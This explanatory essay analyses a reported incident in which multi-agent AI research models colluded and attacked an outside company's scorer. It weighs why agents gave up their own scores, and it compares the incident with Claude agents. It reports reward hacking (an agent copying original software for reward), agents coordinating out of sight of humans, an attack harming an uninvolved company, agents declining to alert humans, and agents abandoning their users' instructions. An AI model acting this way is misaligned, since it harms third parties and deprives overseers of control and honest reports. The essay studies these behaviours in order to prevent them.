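If each agent trains on its own score, an agent that gives up score to help the others loses 0.2 in reward, so training discourages the sacrifice. If all five train on the total score, the same sacrifice raises every agent's reward by 0.2 on average, including the helper's, so training would favour it.

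The sacrifice is worthwhile whenever the other agents gain more than 0.2 points in total, which in a group of five means more than five percentage points for each of the other four. If the same information could help 100 other agents, a gain of a fifth of a percentage point each would offset the loss. Because information is easy to copy, a larger group has more reason to use one agent's run to find it.

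Partial sharing might not be enough to make agents sacrifice their own scores. With the reward-mixing formula, the helper loses 0.2(1 − w) and gains 0.1w, because the average reward of the others rises by 0.1. It gains overall only if w is above 2/3, and full sharing among five agents corresponds to w = 4/5. Agents would also learn to sacrifice if the group earned reward whenever at least one answer was right, rather than for the sum of their scores, because the sacrifice raises the group's chance of success from 67% to 76%. The agents' behaviour is therefore not enough to identify which formula OpenAI used, even if some kind of group reward was responsible.

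Learning to make this sacrifice from a shared reward would take many attempts. The total score varies by about 0.9 points from one group to the next, more than four times the average benefit of the sacrifice, so it would take roughly 160 groups with a sacrifice and 160 without to distinguish the benefit clearly from chance. That is probably few for a company that trains on millions of attempts, but a sacrifice also has to happen by accident before training can reinforce it.

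OpenAI had rewarded teamwork before, through the "team spirit" weight for its Dota 2 agents, so it knew the method, but this is little evidence of how it trained language models seven years later. The hypothesis also assumes that the agents had scores of their own to lose during training. A subagent that only reports to a lead agent submits no answer, so it can learn to be useful without learning to give up a score. The setup that OpenAI describes sounds closer to this arrangement of lead agent and subagents.

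Individual rewards could explain some of the help that didn't lower the helper's own score. Suppose an agent shares an answer, gets another one in return and passes its task. Training doesn't fully separate the actions that led to the reward from the rest, which is known as the credit assignment problem. It therefore makes the sharing more likely too, even if the other agent would have helped anyway. This explanation doesn't extend easily to help that lowers the helper's score, because an agent that fails its own task gets no reward and training discourages what it did. A general habit of helping could still carry over to those cases.

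### Obedience, persistence and reward hacking

The agents may just have been following instructions. A subagent that is rewarded when the lead agent succeeds can usually earn that reward by doing what the lead agent says, without understanding how its work helps. Such an agent might later treat a stranger's message as an instruction too. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have treated requests from others as instructions, and a researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain this.

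Much of the evidence fits the idea that the agents were following instructions. One agent became a coordinator without anyone appointing it and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. KAM1196A wrote, "We should obey collective," before it tried to delay. But the first wave of experiments on the scorer began without recruiters, after agent 49903 suggested the idea. EARLY also weighed the group's gain against its own loss before it agreed, which it would not have needed to do if it were only following instructions.

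Obedience and group reward overlap as explanations. A subagent that earns reward when the lead agent succeeds is training on a shared reward, and obeying may be the easiest way to increase it. The disagreement is then about whether the agents learned from that reward to care about the group's results or to do as other agents ask.

Persistence explains why so many agents were looking for help. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An agent that never gives up on an impossible task has plenty of time to try other things, and its own score is worth little.

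Reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, explains the agents' goals. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it, and received reward for the result.

Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 to get solutions or other agents' records. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent, and 21 joined to help their peers. The categories overlap. An AI model assigned them, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully. These are also reasons for joining the attack, and agents may have given up their scores for different reasons.

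Persistence and reward hacking together can explain most of the incident. Agents with hopeless tasks kept going, and working together was their best chance of finding a way to cheat. Neither motive explains why an agent would help after its own chance was gone. But for agents that thought their score was already worthless, a very slight preference for helping would have been enough, and that preference could arise without a summed reward.

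### A comparison with Claude agents

Similar behaviour in models with different training would help narrow down the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had identical instructions, could coordinate on a forum and were asked to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings counted. Anthropic compared this arrangement with agents that worked in parallel. The 45 agents were allowed to cooperate and shared an aim, so cooperating did not require them to give anything up.

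*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a forum post about Anthropic's research, describes a closer parallel, in which several copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 worked on one codebase with conflicting instructions. They agreed to hold a tournament, and the losers abandoned what their own users had asked for and let the winner take over. The post's author could not tell whether Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate or whether the behaviour emerged by itself.

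Anthropic's agents would be weak support for the group-reward hypothesis if Anthropic used a group reward. If it didn't, they would show that models can learn to concede without one. Losing a tournament is also different from breaking one's own task, because the losing agent agreed to the rule when it might still have won.

### What evidence would decide

The most direct evidence would be the reward formula OpenAI used and an account of how the company scored subagents. Individual rewards throughout training would rule out the group-reward hypothesis. A shared reward would make the hypothesis more plausible but would not prove it, since agents could have learned obedience from the same reward.

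Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same group tasks, one on individual scores and the other on the group's total, then test each alone. If sacrifice appeared only after training on the total, the reward would be the likely cause. OpenAI could also test earlier versions of its research model, where sacrifice should become more common as multi-agent training goes on.

A third approach is to vary the situation. The table shows what an agent should do if giving up would end its chance of passing its own task.

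| Situation | Values the group's total | Follows other agents' requests | Values only its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up would help many others, but nobody asks | Gives up | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Another agent asks, but giving up would help nobody | Keeps trying | Gives up | Keeps trying |
| Another agent asks, and giving up would help many others | Gives up | Gives up | Keeps trying |

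Most of the cases from July resemble the last row, except that the agents thought their own chances were poor. That row doesn't distinguish between the first two explanations, and the agents' low expectations make even the third hard to rule out. A useful test would give agents solvable tasks and make clear that their scores still counted. It could also vary the budget to see whether agents with more time give up their own scores more often or only explore more.

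The existing transcripts might contain some natural tests of this kind, such as agents that had solvable tasks and had not seen a forbidden answer. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so its summaries may make the agents look more altruistic than they were. As with o3's private notes, the agents' stated reasons may be rationalisations.

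### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

Much of what the agents tried to do for each other counts as pro-social behaviour, but it was also part of an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. A reward summed over agents leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose an attack gives each of 700 agents 0.01 points and does 100 points of damage to an outsider. The group's reward rises by 7, so training on that reward favours the attack.

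The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. The attack spread because agents were ready to listen to their peers, and restraint could spread the same way, but it seldom did.

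The agents also stayed loyal to the group instead of reporting to people. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns with fellow agents instead.

Developers are unlikely to respond by abandoning cooperation between agents. Hugging Face's site has spaces where people's agents can work together, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the difficulty as achieving cooperation while avoiding collusion and conflict. Its other examples include Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing an open-source project's maintainer to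 accept malicious code.

OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently during training and to include more examples of harm to third parties. In the example above, each agent that joins the attack gains 0.01 points, so a penalty of 0.02 points per participant would outweigh the gain. If the training system detected only half of the participants, the average penalty would fall to 0.01 points and the agents would break even.

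OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify. Whether this works may depend on why the agents cooperated in July. If an agent had learned to obey whatever it read, learning to distrust messages it can't verify would make it safer. An agent that cooperated because it valued the group's total score would still have a reason to help once it was satisfied that the other agents were real.
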